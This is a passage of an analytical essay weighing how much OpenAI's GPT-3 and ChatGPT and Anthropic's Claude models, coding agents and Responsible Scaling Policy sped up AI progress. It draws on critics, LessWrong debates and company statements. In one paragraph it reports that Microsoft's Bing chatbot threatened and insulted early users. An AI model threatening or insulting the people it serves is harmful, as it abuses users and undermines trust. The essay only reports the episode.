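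| GPT-3, May 2020 (175 billion) | Google's Meena, January 2020 (2.6 billion) | 4 months *before* | No |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher, trained by December 2020 (280 billion) | 7 months, or 18 to publication | Partly |
| GPT-3 | Google's LaMDA, announced May 2021 (137 billion) | 12 months | Partly. It grew out of Meena |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Chinchilla, March 2022 (70 billion) | 22 months | It built on Gopher and corrected OpenAI's scaling laws |
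| GPT-3 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 (540 billion) | 22 months | Largely. It followed GPT-3's approach |
| GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 (175 billion) | 23 months | Yes, a deliberate replication |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's Bard, opened March 2023 | under 4 months | Yes |

Ellen claims that no other company was prepared to train Transformers on text at OpenAI's scale. This is true of GPT-3 but not of GPT-2, since Nvidia and Google had both trained models several times larger than GPT-2 within eight months. Ellen also suggests that only OpenAI was willing to train on text scraped from the web on a large scale, but Google had done so with T5.

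Two dates in the critics' accounts also need correcting. Ellen dates the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when a conference published it, but it had been public since May. The later date makes Gopher seem to have appeared at the same time as GPT-3 instead of seven months after it. Hao writes that Irving joined DeepMind around the time GPT-3's commercial service launched, but he joined eight months earlier, in October 2019.

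The date Irving joined DeepMind matters because he told Ben Cottier, for *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, partly for alignment research, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This looks like good evidence that DeepMind would have built Gopher anyway. But Irving, a safety researcher, had just come from OpenAI, and Hao reports that he circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for scaling language models. DeepMind may therefore have started before GPT-3 and still owed some of its enthusiasm to OpenAI.

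### The effect on research

Cottier, who did his study for Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, made the most careful attempt to put GPT-3's effect into months. He first asked how early the model was. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. When he allowed for the fact that the largest models of any period sit well above the average, the answer fell to two months. A researcher who had trained large models at a safety lab guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other labs in its direction about a year earlier than they would have gone. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

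0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

His 90 per cent range was 5 to 17 months, though he said it should probably be wider. The result depends heavily on the weights given to the separate estimates, which range from two months to more than two years. It is a measure of how surprising GPT-3 was, and a surprising model speeds up the field only if other people change what they do because of it.

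Cottier's second estimate was a best guess that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He thought the two labs already had the engineers, data and computers, and lacked only the insight that such models would be so useful. Attention to GPT-3 rose most after people began posting examples of its output on Twitter, so the commercial service may have done more than the paper to spread that insight.

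Google's chatbot Meena gives another way to estimate the gap. Google trained it with about a third of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and published it four months before GPT-3. If Google had then increased the compute of its largest training run 4.2-fold each year, it would have matched GPT-3's compute around October 2020, five months after OpenAI. That is close to Cottier's guess, but it assumes that Google would have kept spending more on one kind of model without proof that it was worth it.

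Hao's reporting gives some reason to doubt that other companies would have built large language models as soon without OpenAI. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research division, urged the company to pool its scattered computing power and train one giant model. She writes that Google's leaders did not do this until ChatGPT alarmed them. At Facebook, researchers who wanted to build large language models had to scrape together their own compute because the company's leaders were not interested.

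Critics use this to argue that nobody else would have scaled. It also implies that GPT-3 accelerated its rivals less than people assume, since it did not persuade the executives who controlled the money. Dean may not have got the unified effort he wanted, but Google was already training models larger than GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out. In April 2022 it published PaLM, which it had trained with roughly eight times GPT-3's compute.

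Meanwhile computing was getting cheaper for everyone. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's had cost two years earlier. Newer Nvidia chips, up to six times as efficient, account for much of the difference. The engineering had also become easier, partly because Nvidia had released the code for Megatron, which it had built on GPT-2. A model that cost $12 million in 2020 would have attracted many more companies at $2 million, so large language models would almost certainly have arrived eventually without OpenAI.

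The evidence that OpenAI sped up research on large language models is therefore fairly good, and six to eighteen months seems a reasonable estimate of the speedup. A few months would be too low if the memo that Irving took to DeepMind mattered, because without OpenAI there would have been neither the memo nor GPT-3. A speedup of several years would mean that, without OpenAI, DeepMind and Google would have ignored results like Meena and T5 for a long time.

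Safety-minded researchers deserve a large share of the credit or blame for bringing large language models forward. They led the work on the scaling laws, helped build GPT-2 and pushed hardest to make GPT-3 so large. But Radford had started the GPT series without them, and Sutskever already believed in scaling. Without Amodei's group, OpenAI would probably have scaled up more gradually, as some of its researchers preferred. It might then have reached GPT-3's level a year later, and DeepMind could have got there first.

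### ChatGPT and public release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was an improved version of GPT-3, trained with human feedback and available on a free website. It had a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Google declared a "code red" and, in March 2023, released its own chatbot, Bard.

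The evidence that OpenAI sped up the release of language models is much stronger than the evidence that it sped up research. Google announced LaMDA, a language model made for conversation, in May 2021, but still had not released it to the general public when ChatGPT came out a year and a half later. Less than four months after that, Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public. Nothing in Google's laboratories had changed enough to explain the decision. OpenAI had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes and that a rival might use one to threaten Google's search business.

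It is much less clear how long Google would have waited otherwise. Ellen guesses, without having calculated it, that the world would have waited "at least a few years" longer for a product like ChatGPT without OpenAI. Another writer, on LessWrong, put the gap at three to seven years but admitted estimating it by eye. A commenter in the same discussion thought Google and others were only about six months from their own releases.

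Hao's reporting supports the longer estimates. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however talented, would have received $1 billion for such a technology without a clear idea of its uses. She came to believe the same of Silicon Valley, where other companies and investors did not put unlimited sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. She thinks spending that much earlier required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

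Her argument about unlimited sums is convincing, but a product like ChatGPT did not need them. By November 2022 several companies could have built one. Two of Google's chatbot researchers had grown frustrated with its caution and founded a start-up, Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public that September. The same month, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback. Chinese developers had also built models of GPT-3's size, including one that Baidu built with the help of a state-sponsored laboratory.

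Some of these projects owed something to GPT-3, so without OpenAI the world would have lacked more than ChatGPT. If models of that quality had arrived six to 18 months later, and a company had then taken another six to 12 months to offer one to the public, an equivalent of ChatGPT would have appeared between late 2023 and mid-2025, one to two and a half years later than ChatGPT did. Both ranges are assumptions, and the first extends Cottier's estimate, which covers only what rivals learned from GPT-3. On these assumptions, Ellen's "at least a few years" is somewhat too high. It would be right only if Google had stayed cautious while its own former employees sold chatbots to the public.

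Altman and the managers around him were mainly responsible for the decision to release ChatGPT. Amodei had wanted to scale first and release later, and he and his group had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out. The directors with ties to effective altruism apparently had no say in the decision either. The safety community contributed mostly technical work to ChatGPT, and the argument about that contribution has centred on human feedback.

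### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano defended his work on training models with human feedback. He argued that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate examples of good answers. He thought the method would matter more as models improved, but that by then someone would certainly have adopted it for profit. He also expected safety researchers to account for little of the field's progress, because there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed it up.

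His rough guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days). He also argued that holding the method back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later.

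One critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The critic thought that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff included some of the same people, had it. The critic asked why no other lab had done it in the year and a half between the two models if the method was inevitable.

The gap was in fact two and a half years, which supports the critic's argument. But DeepMind's Sparrow is evidence against the claim that nobody else had the method, although Irving, who had led the work on language at OpenAI, was one of its senior authors. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and directly reached the public, many of whom did not know how good language models had become.

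Two OpenAI models happened to provide a test of whether human feedback in its full form made the difference. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly. In late November 2022 it began selling text-davinci-003 as well, which it had trained with a reward model. If full human feedback made the difference, 003 should have been much better than 002. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One user had been unimpressed by 002 in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. The test is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and even 002 had learned from human ratings.

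A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its early users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations, without a reward model. The critic took this to show that imitation could not produce a chatbot fit to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the episode is weak evidence for either view. It does show the risk of releasing a powerful model that a company can't control, and the critic had argued that this kind of control was the great advantage of human feedback.

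The critic also recalled defenders of the work saying in earlier conversations that it would probably not happen without them, and that it would not remove an important obstacle to selling AI. The critic thought ChatGPT's success had disproved the second claim. Christiano replied that somebody was always going to adopt the method, and that his team had worked on it before it mattered commercially. He argued that safety researchers therefore gained several years of experience with it, while companies would have adopted it at about the same time anyway. His argument is coherent but only partly fits the history. By his own account, his team polished the method until it seemed ready for production, and colleagues then put it into products, so OpenAI did not have to start from nothing when the method became valuable.

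Christiano's estimate of a few days also covered only what one person added, whereas the critic was counting the method's whole effect on ChatGPT's success. Human feedback probably made ChatGPT better behaved and let OpenAI release it with more confidence. It seems unlikely that chatbots would have been delayed for years without it, given how well imitation worked and that DeepMind also knew the method.

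Christiano thought the critics could make a stronger argument. In the same discussion, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models at all. That argument applies to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and so more to Amodei's group than to his own.

### The effect on investment

ChatGPT had the largest and most visible effect on investment, and almost nobody disputes that it brought a great deal of money into AI. The Intercept (2026) writes that the race "hit warp speed" after the launch. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to build a new model, Gemini. Hao reports that Mark Zuckerberg deeply regretted sitting out the trend and turned Meta's full resources towards it, and that Chinese companies and investors only then began to fund giant models with enthusiasm.

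The dispute is about how much time that money saved. In their exchange in early 2023, the critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, out of a total that might be $200 billion to $500 billion that year. Christiano accepted that as a possible increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and calculated that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic put it at eight to 16 weeks, arguing that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and that a race between Google and Microsoft would add to the effect.

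These numbers are much smaller than Ellen's "few years", but Ellen was estimating how much earlier a chatbot like ChatGPT arrived, while the other two were estimating how much earlier AGI will arrive because of it. Both kinds of estimate could be right if later progress depends mainly on how fast computing power gets cheaper. OpenAI would then have brought the early steps forward by a year or two and hardly changed when AGI arrives. If progress instead depends on a series of discoveries, each requiring the one before, then making one of them two years early could bring all the later ones forward by nearly as much.

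Progress in language models depends on both compute and algorithms. MIT CSAIL describes a study by researchers from Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University that divides the improvement between the two. As Ellen points out, the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT led Nvidia to make more of them, so the supply of compute, which Christiano's side treats as fixed, has grown partly because of OpenAI. Christiano and the critic also wrote before most of the money had arrived, and both probably underestimated how much there would be. An estimate that OpenAI brought language models forward by only a few weeks therefore seems too low, but nobody has a good way to choose between a few months and a year or more.

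The safety community was directly responsible for little of this investment. Altman raised OpenAI's money, most of it from Microsoft, while Google and Meta spent their own to defend their businesses. The community was indirectly responsible for more, because investors were funding a kind of model that Amodei's group had done much to create. By the time the money arrived, that group had founded Anthropic and was seeking some of the investment itself.

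## Did Anthropic's entry speed AI up further?

When Anthropic was founded in 2021, OpenAI had already published GPT-3 and DeepMind had trained a larger model, so a new lab could no longer speed up AI by showing that scaling worked. It could still do so by alarming its rivals, by attracting money that would otherwise have gone outside AI, or by building better models than anyone else. For its first two years, Anthropic tried to avoid alarming its rivals.

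### The Claude that nobody could use

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly half a year later. Some chronologies put the end of Claude's training in August, which would make the gap about three months.

Dario Amodei explained the decision in February 2026 on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. According to NDTV, he said that releasing a powerful AI too early could have pressured other companies to launch their own without proper safety checks. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). When Anthropic first described the delay, in March 2023, it put more weight on research, though it also wrote that it did not want to speed up capabilities. The later account suits a company that would like credit for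 restraint, but it is close enough to the earlier one to be believable.

Anthropic ended its restraint in stages. It first tested Claude privately for a few months with companies that included Notion, DuckDuckGo and Quora, run by the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo. It then offered Claude more widely on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023).

Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had justified the change by writing that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of that statement, one commenter took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead, and worried about how releasing it would affect the race. GPT-4 was released within days, which made that worry obsolete.

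Anthropic also had a financial reason to start selling Claude. FTX, its largest early investor, went bankrupt in November 2022. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that Claude's limited release began about two months after the bankruptcy and about a month before Google invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude can't have given the world much extra time. If the company had released Claude in the summer of 2022 and set off the rush that ChatGPT set off that winter, the rush would have started three to six months sooner, which is the most time the delay could have gained.

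Anthropic held back Claude to avoid a race, but the benefit may have been limited because a rival can react to a product it has only heard about. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot. A LessWrong commenter had earlier put the chance at about 30 per cent that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If Hao is right, Anthropic's existence led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. The effect was probably small, since OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT and would presumably have released a chatbot by then anyway.

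The two effects of the unreleased Claude roughly cancel out. Amodei gave up a large commercial advantage and probably moved the start of the boom by no more than a few months in either direction.

### What did Anthropic promise about the frontier?

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed its restraint was a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Amodei that the company had committed not to release anything that significantly advanced the frontier. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* recalls this and suggests that Amodei lied to Moskovitz.

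The writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and came away with a more detailed understanding of the policy. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier and do safety research on them, but give the public access only to second-best models. If another company released something better, Anthropic could catch up. This would let it avoid both adding to the race and becoming irrelevant. Gwern thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

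Anthropic never made such a promise in public. In 2023 it made the narrower statement that it generally did not publish its capabilities research and aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. When a LessWrong user raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees, some replied that the company had never explicitly committed to this, but had generally been trying to do it at the time. One employee who had been close to the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed had basically never heard of the idea until 2024.

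Anthropic made a quite different case to other investors, according to a leaked pitch that TechCrunch described in April 2023. It asked for money to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. The model would cost a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

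Gwern did not think this contradicted what Amodei had told him, because a company can be far ahead in its laboratory without releasing its best model. He imagined a market with two leaders. A newcomer would have to spend $10 billion to compete, and the leaders would then cut their prices or release improvements they had been holding back. Nobody would try, much as few companies try to compete with Intel and AMD in processors. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic might want to outrun newcomers such as the French company Mistral while staying level with OpenAI.

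Both readings are possible, but an investor wouldn't naturally understand the pitch either way. Investors would be surprised to learn that a company asking them for a billion dollars had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. One reply was that OpenAI had raised much more from people it told to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation". That shows investors will accept strange terms, but OpenAI had disclosed its terms to them.

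Amodei may simply have changed his mind. One LessWrong user suggests that until mid-2022 Anthropic intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, and that this changed around the end of 2022, perhaps because of ChatGPT. That would explain why people who spoke to Amodei in 2022 and people who read the pitch in 2023 got such different impressions of Anthropic's plans.

### Claude 3

Anthropic released three models, the Claude 3 family, on 4 March 2024. It said the family "sets new industry benchmarks" and that the largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests.

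Opus did particularly well on a set of science questions written so that a search engine would not help. It got about half right, while people with doctorates in the relevant subject get 65 to 75 per cent. Programmers liked it. But Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its results that a newer version of GPT-4 did somewhat better than the figures in its comparison. That version also beat Opus on a set of 267 word puzzles, by 31.0 to 27.3. One user who had written that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier tried it for a full day, then conceded that it advanced it "at least a little".

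Whether this broke a promise depends on which promise Anthropic had made.

| The supposed promise | Who reports it | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally not to publish capabilities research | Anthropic, in public | No |
| Not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" | Moskovitz | Arguably. Opus was better than GPT-4 at some tasks, by a modest margin |
| To give the public only second-best models | Gwern | Yes, if Anthropic's announcement was accurate |

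Anthropic therefore broke no public promise, but at least two well-informed people say Amodei had led them to expect it would act differently. Nobody has published a record of the conversations. A LessWrong user listed possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into a vague remark to a deliberate lie, and argued that even careless wording is serious when a company is raising huge sums to build something dangerous.

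Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating its policy, but it still had not done so when it released its next model that June, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the effective altruists' forum. The post acknowledged that the company might reasonably not consider itself bound, since it had never made a hard public commitment. The question was losing practical importance by then, because Anthropic went on to release models that led the field outright.

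The dispute bears on acceleration because the supposed policy was the main reason to think another frontier lab would be harmless. A lab that always releases the second-best model gives customers nothing they couldn't already get. It puts some pressure on the leader's prices but little on its research. This reasoning no longer applied once Anthropic competed to release the best model.

There is little public evidence that Claude 3 made OpenAI release models sooner. When Claude 3 came out, some people predicted that OpenAI would be under pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, or at least something like a GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 took almost a year and GPT-5 took 17 months. OpenAI did launch GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model, ten weeks after Claude 3. It can't have started that model in response, but it might have brought the launch forward.

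### Did Anthropic split the money or add to it?

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 on the economic grounds that a strong rival to OpenAI slows AI down. If OpenAI alone has the best version of a world-changing technology, it can charge a great deal for it, and investors will pay accordingly. If several labs have comparable models, investors don't know which will win, so they divide their money. They also expect competition to hold down future profits, which should make them invest less in total.

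If a monopolist could expect profits worth $100 billion and two equal competitors would earn $30 billion each, sensible investors would put at most $60 billion into the industry instead of $100 billion. But the argument holds only if investors expect a lasting tie. If they think one lab will eventually take the whole $100 billion, and each has an even chance of winning, total investment need not fall. Each lab also gains more from an extra dollar of research when a small lead could decide the winner.

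Later events have counted against the argument. The investors in Anthropic's first large round valued it at $550 million. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, gives a valuation of $380 billion and describes the company, five years after its founding, as one of the most aggressive at scaling. On its first day of trading in November 2026, the market valued it at about $1.76 trillion, though Nolan reports that its value fell closer to $1 trillion within days. Close rivals have clearly not deterred investors, though investors might have put even more into a single dominant lab.

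Whether Anthropic sped AI up also depends on where the money invested in it would have gone otherwise. LessWrong users disagreed about this after the release of Claude 3. One doubted that Anthropic had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise capital. Another thought that venture capitalists would have backed a different AI start-up that cared less about safety, and that Google would have spent its share on its own models.

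That second guess implies that much of the money would have stayed in AI, which is more convincing for Google, which was already paying for DeepMind, than for Amazon. Amazon's $8 billion gave it a leading model to offer its cloud customers. Without Anthropic, it might have spent the money on its own, weaker models or on warehouses. A good part of Amazon's money was probably new to frontier AI, and this is one of the better reasons to think that Anthropic enlarged the field rather than just dividing it.

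### Coding agents

Anthropic's models became most valuable for programming, partly because their large context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, made it easier to work on large bodies of code. In 2023, Claude 2 could handle about 75,000 words, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT could then, and Claude 3 could handle twice as many as Claude 2. The company that makes Cursor, a programming tool, became Anthropic's largest customer.

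In October 2024 Anthropic was the first leading lab to release an agent that operates a computer by itself, clicking and typing as a person would, though it worked poorly. OpenAI released a similar agent, Operator, three months later. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, which writes and edits software with little supervision. OpenAI followed with a comparable tool in April and Google in June.

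These are the clearest cases of rivals arriving soon after Anthropic, but the short gaps make them hard to interpret. A company can't easily build a good agent from scratch in two or three months, so OpenAI and Google had presumably begun earlier. Anthropic may have hastened their launches by a few weeks or months. It may also have persuaded them to assign more of their researchers and chips to coding. That would matter more, but outsiders can't see it. Even a severe critic of Anthropic conceded that none of its new features up to the end of 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art.

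There is better evidence that rivals changed Anthropic's behaviour. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to stop training models if its safety measures fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Rivals could give the same explanation and cite competition from Anthropic.

Coding agents might also speed up AI more directly, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing code. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that code models were already making researchers more productive, and that such feedback loops could make advanced AI arrive especially swiftly. More than 100 people protested this prospect outside Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026, on the day of the company's stock market debut. Nolan reports that they demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems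 build more powerful ones without people.

Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and an agent does that part four times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of the original time, so research goes about 43 per cent faster. Even an agent that coded instantly would speed research up by only 67 per cent, because the other work would take as long as before. That limit disappears only if AI can also choose the experiments, interpret them and get more out of the same chips.

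Most of this gain would exist without Anthropic. If the next-best agent made coding three times as fast instead of four, research would go 36 per cent faster instead of 43, so research with the better agent would be only about 5 per cent faster than with the next-best one. Rival labs also have their own agents, and Anthropic's terms of use in 2024 forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing AI models. The advantage therefore went mainly to Anthropic's own researchers. As Anthropic moved closer to the frontier, however, speeding up its researchers did more to speed up the frontier itself.

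### Seventeen changes of leader

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead on the index changed hands 17 times, and half of the leaders held it for about seven weeks or less. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

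The lead can change hands often without any lab reacting to another, so frequent changes aren't enough to show that Anthropic broke OpenAI's dominance and that the resulting contest nearly doubled the speed of AI. Suppose three labs improved at the same steady rate and ignored each other, each releasing a model every 21 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced. Every new model would be the best so far, and the lead would change hands every seven weeks, as it did in reality.

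If there were only two labs instead of three, the lead would change every ten and a half weeks. A capability would then reach the public after an average wait of just over five weeks instead of three and a half, so the third lab saved less than two weeks. Anthropic's effect was larger than that if its rivals worked faster because of it, but the count of lead changes can't show whether they did.

The date of the speed-up is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic caused it. Claude 3 could not have caused a general acceleration within a month, since labs had been planning and training their next models well before it appeared. Statistical methods can only approximately date a break in a trend, and several other things happened around the same time.

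One was the development of reasoning models, which labs train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, later in 2024, and the approach brought large gains in mathematics and programming, which many tests measure. Computing power was also growing quickly, because the chips companies had ordered in the rush after ChatGPT were arriving. Among other newcomers, Musk's xAI was building very large computer clusters, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model and its methods in January 2025. All of this would probably have happened without Anthropic, though perhaps not on the same dates.

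Epoch AI's figure is more useful for judging the total acceleration to be divided among possible causes. At a pace 90 per cent faster, two years bring as much progress as 3.8 years did before, which puts the field almost 22 months ahead of the old trend. If Anthropic caused a tenth of the extra speed, it brought AI forward by about two months over those two years. If it caused a quarter, it brought AI forward by five to six months. To have brought AI forward by a full year over the same period, Anthropic would have to have caused more than half of the extra speed, more than reasoning models, chips and every other lab combined. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that each point on the index represents an equal amount of progress.

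### Does it matter who believes in AGI?

Anthropic might also have mattered in another way, which two people on LessWrong argued about in July 2026. One of them thought that people who reason for themselves about advanced AI contribute disproportionately to progress, because they map out what comes next and then often build it. In this person's view, most machine-learning researchers, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, still did not take superintelligence or recursive self-improvement seriously. This person thought that people at Anthropic did, and that this helped them catch up with both labs, and arguably overtake them, from very far behind.

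The other replied that AGI was now "in the water supply". When hardly anyone else believed in AGI, the safety community did a small share of all capabilities work but a much larger share of the work by people aiming for AGI, and so it helped to create the AGI labs. Now that many researchers and every leading lab aim for AGI, persuading one more friend to work on AI safety should speed AI up much less. This person admitted that this was not clear-cut.

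The first person was not persuaded, replying that many researchers now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, and that they will be less inventive about the future than people who believed in it when it was odd. The same person argued that helping to create a lab should also count as capabilities work, and that the safety community therefore did a very significant fraction of the field's capabilities work over the past decade. They thought that even METR, which measures what AI systems can do, contributed more to acceleration than its founder, Beth Barnes, realised.

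The two positions differ less on Anthropic than they appear to. The argument that AGI has become mainstream applies to someone entering the field in 2026. Anthropic's founders started their lab in 2021, before ChatGPT, when by both accounts such people were scarce and influential. So even under the more reassuring position, they sped up AI then.

It is harder to show that belief in AGI was the reason for Anthropic's success. Its founders also had experience with GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and later billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. Their belief may have led them to seek that experience and to spend the money single-mindedly, but DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg believed in AGI in 2010, and OpenAI still reached GPT-3 first. Belief probably helps a lab choose an ambitious direction, but the lab also needs to bet on the right approach and have good engineers and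 a great many chips.

### A smaller speed-up, more clearly theirs

The main difference between Anthropic's case and OpenAI's is the state of the field when each company entered it. OpenAI pursued very large language models when its rivals were half-hearted about them, and by the estimates for GPT-3 it brought that research forward by six to 18 months. By the time Anthropic had a product, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all determined to build such models, and when Anthropic discovered something, someone else was usually close behind.

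Anthropic's founding may even have slowed AI at first. The people who left OpenAI to start it had led the work on GPT-3, and OpenAI took almost three years to produce GPT-4, compared with 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Much of that delay must have come from the size of the project, but losing experienced leaders can't have helped. For a year or two, Anthropic probably moved talent between labs more than it added new talent, and it kept its best work private.

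That changed once it became a leader. A small lab in third place can join the competition without much effect, but when one lab repeatedly has the best model, the others have to beat it. Anthropic has also grown from seven people to more than 5,000 and raised more capital than some of its early supporters ever expected. A speed-up of two to six months by late 2026 seems a fair guess, assuming Anthropic caused roughly a tenth to a quarter of the faster progress since 2024. The true figure could be close to zero if rivals would have spent and hurried just as much without it, or well over six months if fear of Anthropic drove their budgets. Rivals' internal plans would settle the question, but they are not public.

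The AI safety community is more responsible for this speed-up than for OpenAI's, because Anthropic's founders, early money and first staff came mostly from that community. Altman decided to release ChatGPT, whereas at Anthropic one of those founders decided to keep the first Claude private and, two years later, to compete for the lead.

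## Was the gain in safety worth the time it may have cost?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI, their founders can argue that they also made it safer. Their best evidence is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 and other labs soon imitated.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. The company sorted these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and left the highest levels mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would be like.

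Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks in rules for frontier developers.

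This is much better evidence for a race to the top than Dario Amodei's stories about recruitment, because anyone can check the dates and read the documents. It doesn't show that Anthropic was necessary, since public alarm about AI rose sharply in 2023 and OpenAI and DeepMind might have written something similar within a year or so. But somebody had to write the first one, and a company with its own models could show that the rules were workable. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 safeguards, which include programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have built similar filters.

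Anthropic admits that other parts of the plan failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were also ambiguous. The company wrote that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

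### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic accepted in its original policy that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version.

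Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do safety research. Karnofsky has said that too many of its rivals don't believe in the risks and would be delighted to see it drop out. This is the old argument for keeping the most safety-minded lab ahead, which Anthropic was now using against its own safety promise. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

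Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided it was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not have honoured. They had already thought a pause unlikely, partly because the policy had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the policy's second version, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to October 2024, to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

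Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's stronger safeguards if the cost was comparable. But it still judges most of its own progress, and it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions. The requirements that have become law are the policy's most durable achievement, because a company can't repeal them.

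The promise to pause was also the most important part of the policy for anyone worried about the speed of AI development. A filter that blocks weapons requests makes a model safer to release, but it barely changes when the next model comes out.

### Research, regulation and saying no

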